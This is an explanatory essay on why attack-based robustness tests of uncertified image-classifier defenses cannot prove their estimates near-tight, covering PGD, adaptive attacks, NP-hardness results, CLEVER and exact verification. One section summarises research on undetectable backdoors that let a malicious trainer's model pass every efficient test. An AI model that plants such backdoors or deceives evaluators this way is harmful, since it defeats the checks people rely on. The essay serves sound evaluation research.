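# Why robustness tests of uncertified defenses cannot be shown to be near-tight, and what counts as evidence that they are thorough

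## What a robustness test measures and what it leaves open

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within an allowed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the best-studied case, an attacker alters the colours of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a model that had named the object correctly now names a different one, often with high confidence. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) lists other fields in which researchers have produced such inputs, including robotics, malware detection and language processing.

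A defense is any change to a model, or to its training, that aims to make adversarial examples rarer. Some defenses come with a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's answer. Most do not, and the evidence for them consists of failed attacks. Researchers attack the model and report the share of test images it still classifies correctly. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models in the largest track of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such results. The most robust of them classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under attack. Its true robustness may be 75% or much lower, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

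### The threat model

A robustness figure has no meaning without a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In the simplest threat model, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong answer.

The largest RobustBench track uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may change all of these numbers at once, each by at most 8 in either direction, but must keep them between 0 and 255 so that the image stays valid. Researchers usually rescale the range to run from 0 to 1 and write the limit as ε = 8/255. It is called an ℓ∞ limit because the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single number.

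*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took its limit of 8/255 from earlier work, where researchers had chosen such limits so that the image's true class should stay the same. If a picture of a cat still shows a cat after every allowed change, any other answer from the model is a mistake.

Real attackers do not have to keep each pixel change within 8/255. They can rotate an image, for instance, which changes many pixels by far more. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that threat models with such bounds are highly limited, but defend them for their precision. They also argue that a model which fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. But a model that withstands small bounded changes may still fail under realistic ones, so even a perfect score at 8/255 would be little evidence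 of robustness to rotations.

Robustness tests usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the full workings of the defense. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A defense may likewise keep a small, replaceable secret. For example, it may draw fresh random numbers for every input, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

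### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Let x be a test image, y its correct class, f(x) the model's answer, and B(x) the set of all images within the limit of x. Write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

robust accuracy = average over test images of ( minimum over x′ in B(x) of 1[ f(x′) = y ] )

The minimum makes this a worst-case measure, so a single bad point anywhere in B(x) brings the image's score to 0.

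Computing the minimum directly is infeasible. If colour values are whole numbers, each of the 3,072 has up to 17 permitted settings, so the region around a single photograph contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Random sampling works well for estimating averages but is a poor way to find a minimum. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches deliberately may find one in a few steps.

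An attack replaces the minimum by a single point. Given x, it returns some image a(x) inside B(x), and the tester checks whether the model still answers y there. The minimum over a region can never exceed the value at one of its points, so

1[ f(a(x)) = y ] ≥ minimum over x′ in B(x) of 1[ f(x′) = y ]

Measured robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after an attack, is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy on those images. This holds for every attack, even a weak one. An attack that returned each image unchanged would yield the model's ordinary accuracy, which is a valid but useless upper bound. A tester who runs several attacks can count an image as broken if any of them broke it, and the combined bound is then at least as tight as the best bound from a single attack.

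Certificates work from the other side. If a verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, shows that the model answers y everywhere in B(x), the minimum for that image is 1. Verifiers also fail on images that are in fact robust, because time runs out or because their approximations are too coarse. The share of images with a certificate for the correct class is therefore a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

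Much of the literature states the same inequality in terms of loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. This reverses the inequality, so an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss under a particular attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A model with few adversarial examples can get the same good score as a model with many that the attack misses.

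The gap between the bounds depends heavily on the model. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both bounds for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture at 8/255. The network they trained with certification in mind kept 36.69% accuracy under attack, and a verifier certified 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy lies in a band less than one point wide. The other network, which they trained only to withstand attacks, kept 41.99%. Their verifier certified none of the first ten images within a time limit of 1,000 seconds, and they put the network's certified accuracy at about zero. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from roughly 0 to 42%.

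The narrow band for the certified network cannot be assumed to hold for the network without certificates, because the training that made certification possible produced a different kind of model. That model was also less accurate, classifying 53.69% of unaltered images correctly, against 73.55% for the network without certificates. Complete verifiers could settle every image given enough time, but their running time can grow exponentially.

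### How PGD searches

Most attacks in use are variants of projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for both attack and training. The attacker picks a loss function L, typically the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The search starts at a random point x₀ in B(x) and repeats the update

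xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(xₜ, y) ) )

The gradient ∇L contains one entry for each of the 3,072 numbers in the image. The sign of an entry indicates whether raising that number would raise or lower the loss. PGD keeps only the sign, so every number with a nonzero entry moves by α, the step size. Proj then returns the image to the allowed region, which for an ℓ∞ limit means clipping each number to its allowed range. For example, suppose a colour value is 120 in the original photograph and may range from 112 to 128. If it is now 127 and a step of size 2 would take it to 129, Proj sets it to 128. After a fixed number of steps, the attack stops and the tester checks the model's answer.

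A random restart runs PGD again from a different starting point in B(x). The tester keeps the best result, so an image counts as broken if even one run out of twenty succeeds. Restarts matter because the loss over B(x) usually has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs a nearby one, which may not be the highest. PGD also needs gradients that guide it toward a successful attack. Some models lack them, which researchers call gradient masking.

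The measured accuracy therefore depends on the tester's choice of step count, step size, restarts and loss. On a CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 8, Mądry and colleagues found 56.1% accuracy after a one-step attack, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20. They also varied restarts on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Accuracy there was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 91.8% after one run of 100 steps, 90.4% after 20 runs of 40 steps and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps. All four MNIST tests used the same network, whose robust accuracy on those digits was fixed and no higher than 89.3%, so the single 40-step run overstated it by at least 3.9 points.

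Later attackers can lower a figure in the same way. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench now uses. For a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, it lowered the reported robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%. The earlier figure was a correct upper bound, but it was three points looser than the new one, and we don't know how loose the new one is.

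### Training with the attack inside

Adversarial training uses the same search to build a defense. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the objective:

minimize over θ the average of ( maximum over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) )

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The trainer repeats this for each new batch, restarting PGD against the updated weights. Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps of size 2 with a limit of 8 for their CIFAR-10 network.

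Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, shows that under suitable conditions, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at the attacked point also lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not quite hold for these networks, because the loss is not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They rely instead on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

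Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points PGD reaches, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the inner maximum were exact and small enough for every image, the training objective would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the model on those images. Without an exact maximum, the trained model is still an uncertified defense and still has to be tested with attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn against using only the training attack, since the model may have adjusted to that attack's weaknesses.

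### Adaptive attacks

A standard attack with default settings was designed against earlier models and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. Researchers therefore call for adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense with full knowledge of how it works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add that the attacker must start after the defense is completely specified and be restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders change anything in response, the attacker may attack again.

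In one case, Athalye and colleagues adapted an attack to a defense that resized each image to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it. The defense's designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and the model kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They had dismissed an attack over a larger range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at every step and averaged the gradients, so that the altered image would fool the model under patterns the attack had never tried. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, with no pixel value changing by more than 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 8/255).

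The word "adaptive" describes how someone built an attack and doesn't imply that the attack is strong. The designers of the resizing defense had also adapted their attack to some extent. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defenses. Almost all had already faced adaptive attacks from their own designers, yet the team lowered the accuracy of every one. Like any failed attack, a failed adaptive attack gives the tester only an upper bound on robust accuracy, though the tester hopes it is a tighter one.

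### A thousand images

Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images. An attack then breaks 350 of the 900, and a verifier certifies 300 of the remaining 550.

| Status of the image | Number | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 100 | No |
| Broken by the attack | 350 | No |
| Certified | 300 | Yes |
| Neither broken nor certified | 250 | Undecided |

Measured robust accuracy is (900 − 350) / 1,000, or 55%, and certified accuracy is 30%. True robust accuracy is between 30%, if all 250 undecided images have an adversarial example that the attack missed, and 55%, if none do.

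A measured figure is near-tight when it lies within a small stated margin of the true one. With a margin of two points, the 55% is near-tight if at most 20 of the undecided images have an adversarial example. The attack broke 350 images, so at most 370 of the 900 can be breakable, and the attack must have broken at least about 95% of the breakable ones. If it missed one breakable image in ten, 389 images are breakable and the true figure is near 51%. If it missed one in three, 525 are breakable and the true figure is 37.5%. All of these cases are consistent with the table, and the tester does not know the attack's miss rate.

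Search error is the difference between the measured figure and the true one on these same 1,000 images. It is distinct from sampling error, which arises because the 1,000 images are only a sample of those the model might be given. For a share of 55%, the standard error from sampling is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), about 1.6 points, so the usual 95% interval extends about 3 points either way. Certified results also have sampling error because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a proof about particular images proves nothing about any other image.

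Testing more images reduces sampling error but not search error. With 1,000 images, allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range from 30–55% to about 27–58%. If the tester used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found the same proportions, the range would be about 29–56%. With unlimited images, it would still be 30–55%. An ordinary test score is an unbiased estimate, too high on some samples and too low on others. Uesato and colleagues note that loss under attack is biased because it can only understate the worst-case loss, so any search error makes the measured accuracy too high.

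Published error bars do not cover adversarial examples that the attack never found, though they are easy to misread that way. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), for example, reports 76.63% ± 0.76 for a randomized, uncertified defense on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, after an attack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. Testing more images would not make the 0.76 account for examples the attack missed, whatever variation it describes.

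For most uncertified defenses, the uncertainty is greater than in the table because there is no useful lower bound on robust accuracy. Without the 300 certificates, 550 images would be undecided, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 55%. Believing that it is near 55% means believing that, for nearly all of those 550 images, the attack failed because no adversarial examples exist. What evidence, short of a proof, could justify that belief?

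## Why a failed attack cannot prove that the estimate is near-tight

### Near-tightness as a certificate

Let U be a model's measured robust accuracy and R its true robust accuracy on the same test images. The measured figure is near-tight with margin η when

U − R ≤ η, or equivalently R ≥ U − η

The second form is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Anyone who proves that the measured figure U is within η of the true value therefore also proves that at least a fraction U − η of the test images is robust, which is a certificate for the test set as a whole.

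In the example of 1,000 images, a proof that the 55% estimate is within two percentage points of the true value would establish that at least 530 images are robust. A counting argument might prove this without showing which images are robust, and it would still raise the lower bound from the verifier's 30% to 53%.

The converse also holds: if the certified share of the test set is at least U − η, the measured figure is near-tight. Proving near-tightness is therefore the same task as certifying that share, and nobody has done it for an uncertified defense. Another attack can lower U or leave it unchanged, but it never provides a lower bound on R.

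A tester could save work by sampling. Suppose the tester randomly picked 150 of the 550 images that survived the attack, and a complete verifier certified them all. The tester could then say with 95% confidence that at most about 2% of the survivors, or 11 images, have an adversarial example. But this still requires 150 certificates, and Melis and colleagues obtained none for the network they had trained only to withstand attacks.

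### What each answer needs as evidence

A single adversarial example proves that an image is not robust, no matter how the attacker found it. Anyone can check the example by confirming that it lies within the limit and running the model on it once. Robustness is a claim about every point in B(x), so no single point can prove it.

A failed attack shows only that the model answered correctly at the points the attack tried. Twenty PGD runs of 100 steps try about 2,000 points, a tiny fraction of the perturbation region. For any such set of points, there is another network that has the same outputs and gradients at all of them but gives a wrong answer elsewhere in the region. The tester cannot tell from those points alone which of the two networks they are testing.

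A white-box tester also has the weights, which determine the model's output on every input. In principle, they are enough to settle whether the estimate is near-tight. The obstacle is the amount of computation this takes, which is the subject of many results in complexity theory.

### The exact question is NP-complete

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, whose neurons compute a weighted sum and replace it with 0 if it is negative. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) asked whether any input to such a network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Searching for an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ limit is a case of this problem, because the limit is a set of linear constraints on the input, and "a wrong class scores higher than the right one" is a linear constraint on the output.

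They showed that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is the input itself. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

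The proof translates logic into neurons. In the problem 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues turn each variable into an input between 0 and 1 and each clause into a small group of neurons that computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the clause's three terms, and "not c" enters as 1 − c. The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A last node adds up the results for all n clauses, so it reaches n only when every clause holds. Further neurons keep each input close to 0 or 1. A program that could quickly decide, for every ReLU network, whether such an input exists would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

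Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof but saw no reason to doubt its conclusion. For example, evidence counts only if a computer can read it quickly, and the original proof set no limit on how many digits the input might need. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), shows that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

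Verification is no easier for narrow networks. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four neurons in any layer. With six per layer, the result extends to common smooth alternatives to ReLU, even if either answer is accepted in cases close to the boundary.

The problem would be easier if the network had few inputs, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and size n, simple enumeration takes time that grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. For a CIFAR-10 image, with two layers and n = 1,000, the formula gives about 10⁹²¹⁶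 steps.

NP-completeness also limits which robust cases can be certified with short proofs. If deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete, then deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, which few researchers expect, no proof system has a short, quickly checkable proof for every robust case. Even someone who knew that a case was robust might therefore be unable to give others such a proof.

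### Approximate answers can be just as hard

Guaranteeing an estimate within 49 percentage points of the true robust accuracy at a fixed limit, for every network, is as hard as finding the exact value. If a test set has a single image, its robust accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so a program that always came within 49 points would reveal which. Accepting an approximate answer therefore doesn't make the problem easier, as it does for some other NP-hard problems.

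One might hope to do better by measuring distance, since the size of the smallest successful change can take many values. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, examined this problem for the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all the inputs. Let r₀ be the smallest ℓ1 change that turns a network's output positive. An algorithm with approximation ratio α returns a number r that satisfies

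r₀ ≤ r ≤ α · r₀

Researchers have proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the smallest adversarial change to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n on every network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, so we can't expect such an algorithm to come within a factor much below nine on all networks of that size.

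The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element. Each set becomes an input, and each element becomes a hidden neuron. Raising an input from 0 to 1 corresponds to choosing its set, and the output turns positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. The smallest ℓ1 change that makes the output positive therefore equals the size of the smallest cover, and complexity theorists had already shown that set cover is hard to approximate within this ratio.

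The same paper also makes the argument about certificates in terms of distance. If an attack guarantees that its result r is at most α times the true minimum, then r/α is a proven lower bound on that minimum. Such an attack is therefore a verifier, and the same hardness theorem applies to it. The theorem covers only the ℓ1 distance and does not automatically extend to the ℓ∞ limits used in most robustness tests.

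### Random noise on the weights does not help

Hard cases of this kind look contrived. Their weights fit together exactly, so a little noise might destroy the structure that makes them hard. Something similar happens with the simplex method for linear optimization. It is slow on some specially built problems, but adding small random noise to the numbers in them makes it provably fast on average.

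Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that a similar workaround fails for exact verification. In the paper's model, an adversary picks a network, and Gaussian noise then shifts every weight and bias independently. No verifier can always be correct and run in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

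The proof makes the hard cases robust to noise by giving them a wide gap. It turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network whose highest possible output is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. It is already NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The highest output is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a gap of at least m/60 on each side. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it grows more slowly than the gap. The correct answer therefore stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), which exceeds 99.96% for the 64 or more clauses the construction uses.

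If the two cases differed by only one clause, the gap would stay fixed as the number of noisy weights grew, and the noise would eventually exceed it. So the theorem means that noise is not guaranteed to make every network easier to verify, though it may still do so for some.

### A non-robust model that passes every efficient test

The hardness theorems leave open what a tester would observe on a model that is secretly fragile. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used ideas from cryptography to address this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They considered a malicious trainer who delivers a model with a backdoor. With a secret key, the trainer can flip the model's answer on any input by changing that input slightly.

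Imagine an ideal training method that always returns a classifier h with no adversarial examples. Suppose that this method admits an undetectable backdoor. A malicious trainer can then return a different classifier, h̃, which no efficient algorithm can tell apart from h without the key. Every input to h̃ has an adversarial example, because the key produces one. Yet for every efficient test T that examines a model and returns "pass" or "fail",

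Pr[ T(h̃) passes ] ≈ Pr[ T(h) passes ]

and the difference is negligible. A test that passes 99% of the robust classifiers also passes about 99% of the backdoored ones.

An attack is a test of this kind. It can never succeed against h, which has no adversarial examples, so an attack that often succeeded against h̃ could be used to distinguish h̃ from h. If h̃ classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly, every efficient attack will give an estimated robust accuracy of about 90%, although the true figure is 0%. The same holds for any combination of attacks, restarts and diagnostic checks, as long as the whole procedure is efficient and the tester does not have the key.

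The argument fails if an efficient verifier can certify h. The verifier could not certify h̃ at the same limit, because the robustness claim is false for h̃ and a false claim has no valid proof. Running the verifier on both models would therefore distinguish them. So if an efficient verifier can reliably certify the models that a training method produces, the method admits no undetectable backdoor of this kind.

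The argument depends on the existence of undetectable backdoors, which Goldwasser and colleagues proved for particular kinds of model under standard cryptographic assumptions:

| What the tester can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| The whole model, including its weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features (random Fourier features) | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
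| The whole model, including its weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and cryptographers use them to design codes that should resist quantum computers. Sparse PCA involves determining whether random-looking data contain a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates. Its difficulty rests on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network.

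The result for arbitrary classifiers is stronger than the table suggests. Someone who reads the weights may notice that the trainer has altered the model, but without the key, no efficient procedure can use those weights to find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree. So if the original was robust, a white-box attack on the altered model will fail just as a query-based one does.

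The two results for testers who can inspect everything cover a much narrower range of models. In both, the hidden layer's weights come straight from a random number generator, and the malicious trainer tampers only with the randomness. Practical networks usually start from random weights too, but gradient descent then changes them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) has since extended provable undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, also assuming that sparse PCA is hard.

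### How far these results reach

NP-hardness concerns algorithms that must work on every network, so a verifier could still run quickly on every network anyone has trained. Katz and colleagues saw a mild version of this when their verifier proved several properties of aircraft-control networks with 300 ReLU neurons. Such a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, but the verifier could ignore many of the neurons. Soltanalian likewise says that the noise theorem does not predict running times on trained networks. The theorem does not rule out fast methods that exploit special architectures or wide margins produced by training.

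*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that finding the worst change is NP-hard for ReLU networks, but it also identifies a provably easier case. This case requires a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L as the input moves. The method subtracts a penalty from the loss equal to γ/2 times the squared distance from the original image. When γ exceeds L, the penalized loss has a single peak, which gradient ascent reliably finds. The paper uses this to derive certificates for small amounts of robustness. Larger allowed changes correspond to a smaller γ, and the guarantee disappears when γ drops below L. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough, which is consistent with the hardness result of Bournez and colleagues for smooth networks.

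The backdoor argument has a different limit, because it requires someone who chose the model in order to deceive. An honest trainer has no key and no reason to think one exists. The argument also does not estimate how often ordinary training produces a network with adversarial examples that attacks cannot find, which could be almost never.

One could also reasonably object to robust accuracy as a measure of security because it counts all adversarial examples, including those that are infeasible to find. If only the holder of a key can produce them, and there is no key, the model is safe in practice from every efficient attacker. But a failed attack does not show that the remaining examples are infeasible to find. The theorems cover all efficient algorithms, whereas a tester has run only a handful, and a later attack may easily find an example that those few missed. AutoAttack found such examples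 for the model by Mądry and colleagues, lowering its reported robust accuracy by three points.

Assuming the standard conjectures hold, the theorems show that no efficient test of the finished model can be reliable for all networks, but they do not show that any particular honestly trained network is hard to assess. To infer near-tightness from a failed attack, a tester must also assume that such attacks rarely miss on this kind of network. That assumption is about what training tends to produce, and support for it has to come from observation, such as cases where a complete verifier has computed the exact answer.

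### CLEVER and the estimated lower bound

If proving a lower bound takes too much computation, a tester might be able to estimate one instead. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that does this without running any attack.

The score uses the model's margin, which is the amount by which the score of the predicted class exceeds that of a rival class. Let g(x) be this margin at the original image, and let L be the largest size that the gradient of g reaches anywhere in a region around x. The margin cannot shrink faster than L per unit of distance, so no change within the region that is smaller than

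g(x) / L

can make the rival class win. With a margin of 3 and a maximum gradient of 60, for example, the model's preference over that rival is safe against all changes smaller than 0.05. If L were known exactly, this would be a certificate.

Computing L means finding a maximum over a high-dimensional region, which is again a hard search problem, so CLEVER estimates L from random samples. In their experiments, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 points around each image, computed the gradient at every point and kept the largest gradient norm in each batch. They then used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to the 500 maxima, and took that limit as their estimate of L.

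For nearly all images, a standard statistical test found no significant departure from the fitted distribution. But passing such a test does not prove that the distribution is right, and the distribution's upper end extrapolates beyond the sampled gradients. If a small part of the region has a much steeper gradient, the samples can miss it. The estimate of L is then too low, and the supposedly safe distance is too large.

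Their own results include such errors. On the image classifier Inception-v3, they compared the score with the size, in Euclidean distance, of changes that an attack had already used successfully. A true lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful change, but the score did so for 25% of the images when the attack aimed for the class that the model considered least likely. The share was 4% for two other large networks, and zero in the ℓ∞ comparisons on all three networks. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was usually small. This check catches an error only where an attack has found an adversarial example closer than the score allows, so it provides little information about images on which the attack did badly.

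An estimate can also be too cautious. On one CIFAR-10 network, successful ℓ∞ attacks needed an average change of 0.018, while the average CLEVER score was 0.002. The paper reporting these figures suggests that a large gap may mean a better attack exists that nobody has found yet. The gap may equally arise because g(x)/L assumes the steepest slope all the way to the boundary.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is an ordinary undefended network with a staircase function in front of it that rounds each colour value to one of about 256 levels. The network remains as fragile as before. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled points, and CLEVER scores the network as perfectly robust.

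CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The theory then applies, but the samples still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. If the ramps take up one trillionth of the range of each of the 3,072 colour values, the chance that all 512,000 sampled points miss every ramp is about 99.8%.

Goodfellow also pointed out that CLEVER can fail without anyone intending it. When a neuron is pushed far into its flat range, its gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed. Gradient masking creates the same difficulty for attacks.

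The CLEVER team (Weng, Zhang and colleagues) replied within the year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They stressed that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their model works. Such designers can handle a staircase with a technique from Athalye and colleagues that computes gradients as if the staircase left the image unchanged. The team tested this on 100 images with a large classifier. Rounding the colours more coarsely lowered the average score from 0.142 to 0.102 when the rival was the runner-up class, so the rounding no longer made the model look more robust. They added that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and that its many random samples are likely to fall outside small flat areas. They concluded that their results resolve Goodfellow's concerns.

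The reply fixes the staircase example for a user who knows that the staircase is there, but Goodfellow had already granted that such a user might get reasonable estimates. His objection about silent failures still applies, because a user must recognize the problem before applying the remedy. The reply also does not turn the score into a bound, and Weng and colleagues still call it an estimated lower bound.

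There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a better estimator would close the gap in general. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate L for every ReLU network when distances are ℓ1 or ℓ∞. The unavoidable error factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. The theorem does not strictly apply to CLEVER, because CLEVER draws random samples, but CLEVER has no accuracy guarantee either. In their work on certified bounds, Weng and colleagues found that CLEVER came close to the true minimum distance on networks small enough for an exact calculation, but acknowledged that it provides no certificate.

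## How far attacks fall short when the exact answer is known

The hardness theorems concern the worst case, but some trained networks are easy enough to verify exactly. Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either an adversarial example or a certificate that none exists for every image. Researchers can then compare the network's true robust accuracy with its accuracy under attack to see how much the attack missed.

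### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) built a complete verifier for ReLU networks in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The verifier uses a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that none exist.

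Most of the robustness question is linear, including the network's weighted sums and the limit on each pixel. The exception is the ReLU, y = max(0, x), which bends at 0. The verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each unit's input x that hold for every allowed change to the image. If u ≤ 0, the unit always outputs 0, and if l ≥ 0, it always outputs x. In both cases the unit is called stable, and a single linear equation describes it.

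A unit is unstable if l is negative and u is positive. For each unstable unit, the verifier adds a binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

The variable a fixes which side of the bend the unit is on. Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0 and x to be at most 0, while setting a = 1 forces y to equal x and both to be at least 0.

Larger limits tend to make more units unstable. Suppose a unit computes x = 2p − 3q from two pixels with original values p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. If each pixel may move by 0.05, x stays between 0.15 and 0.65, so the unit is stable. If each may move by 0.1, x can range from −0.1 to 0.9, so the unit is unstable and needs a binary variable.

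The solver starts by allowing each a to take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that is quick to solve. If even this looser problem has no solution, no adversarial example exists. Otherwise the solver may have to pick an unstable unit, treat a = 0 and a = 1 as separate problems, and repeat. With k unstable units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so each additional unit can double the work. In practice, the solver can often rule out many combinations at once. On one MNIST network, it settled over 95% of the images without splitting on any unit.

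Verification time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at a perturbation limit of 0.1. The network trained for certification had 121 unstable units for an average image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. The adversarially trained network had 546 unstable units, and verification took 136 seconds. A CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units took only 15 seconds per image, because about 98% of its units were stable.

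### PGD compared with the exact error

Tjeng and colleagues reported their results as error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy and includes images that the network gets wrong before any change. An attack can understate this error but not overstate it. They tested four MNIST networks with the same small convolutional design, each trained for certification at a different limit. The verifier settled every test image for all four.

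| Limit ε | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Breakable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
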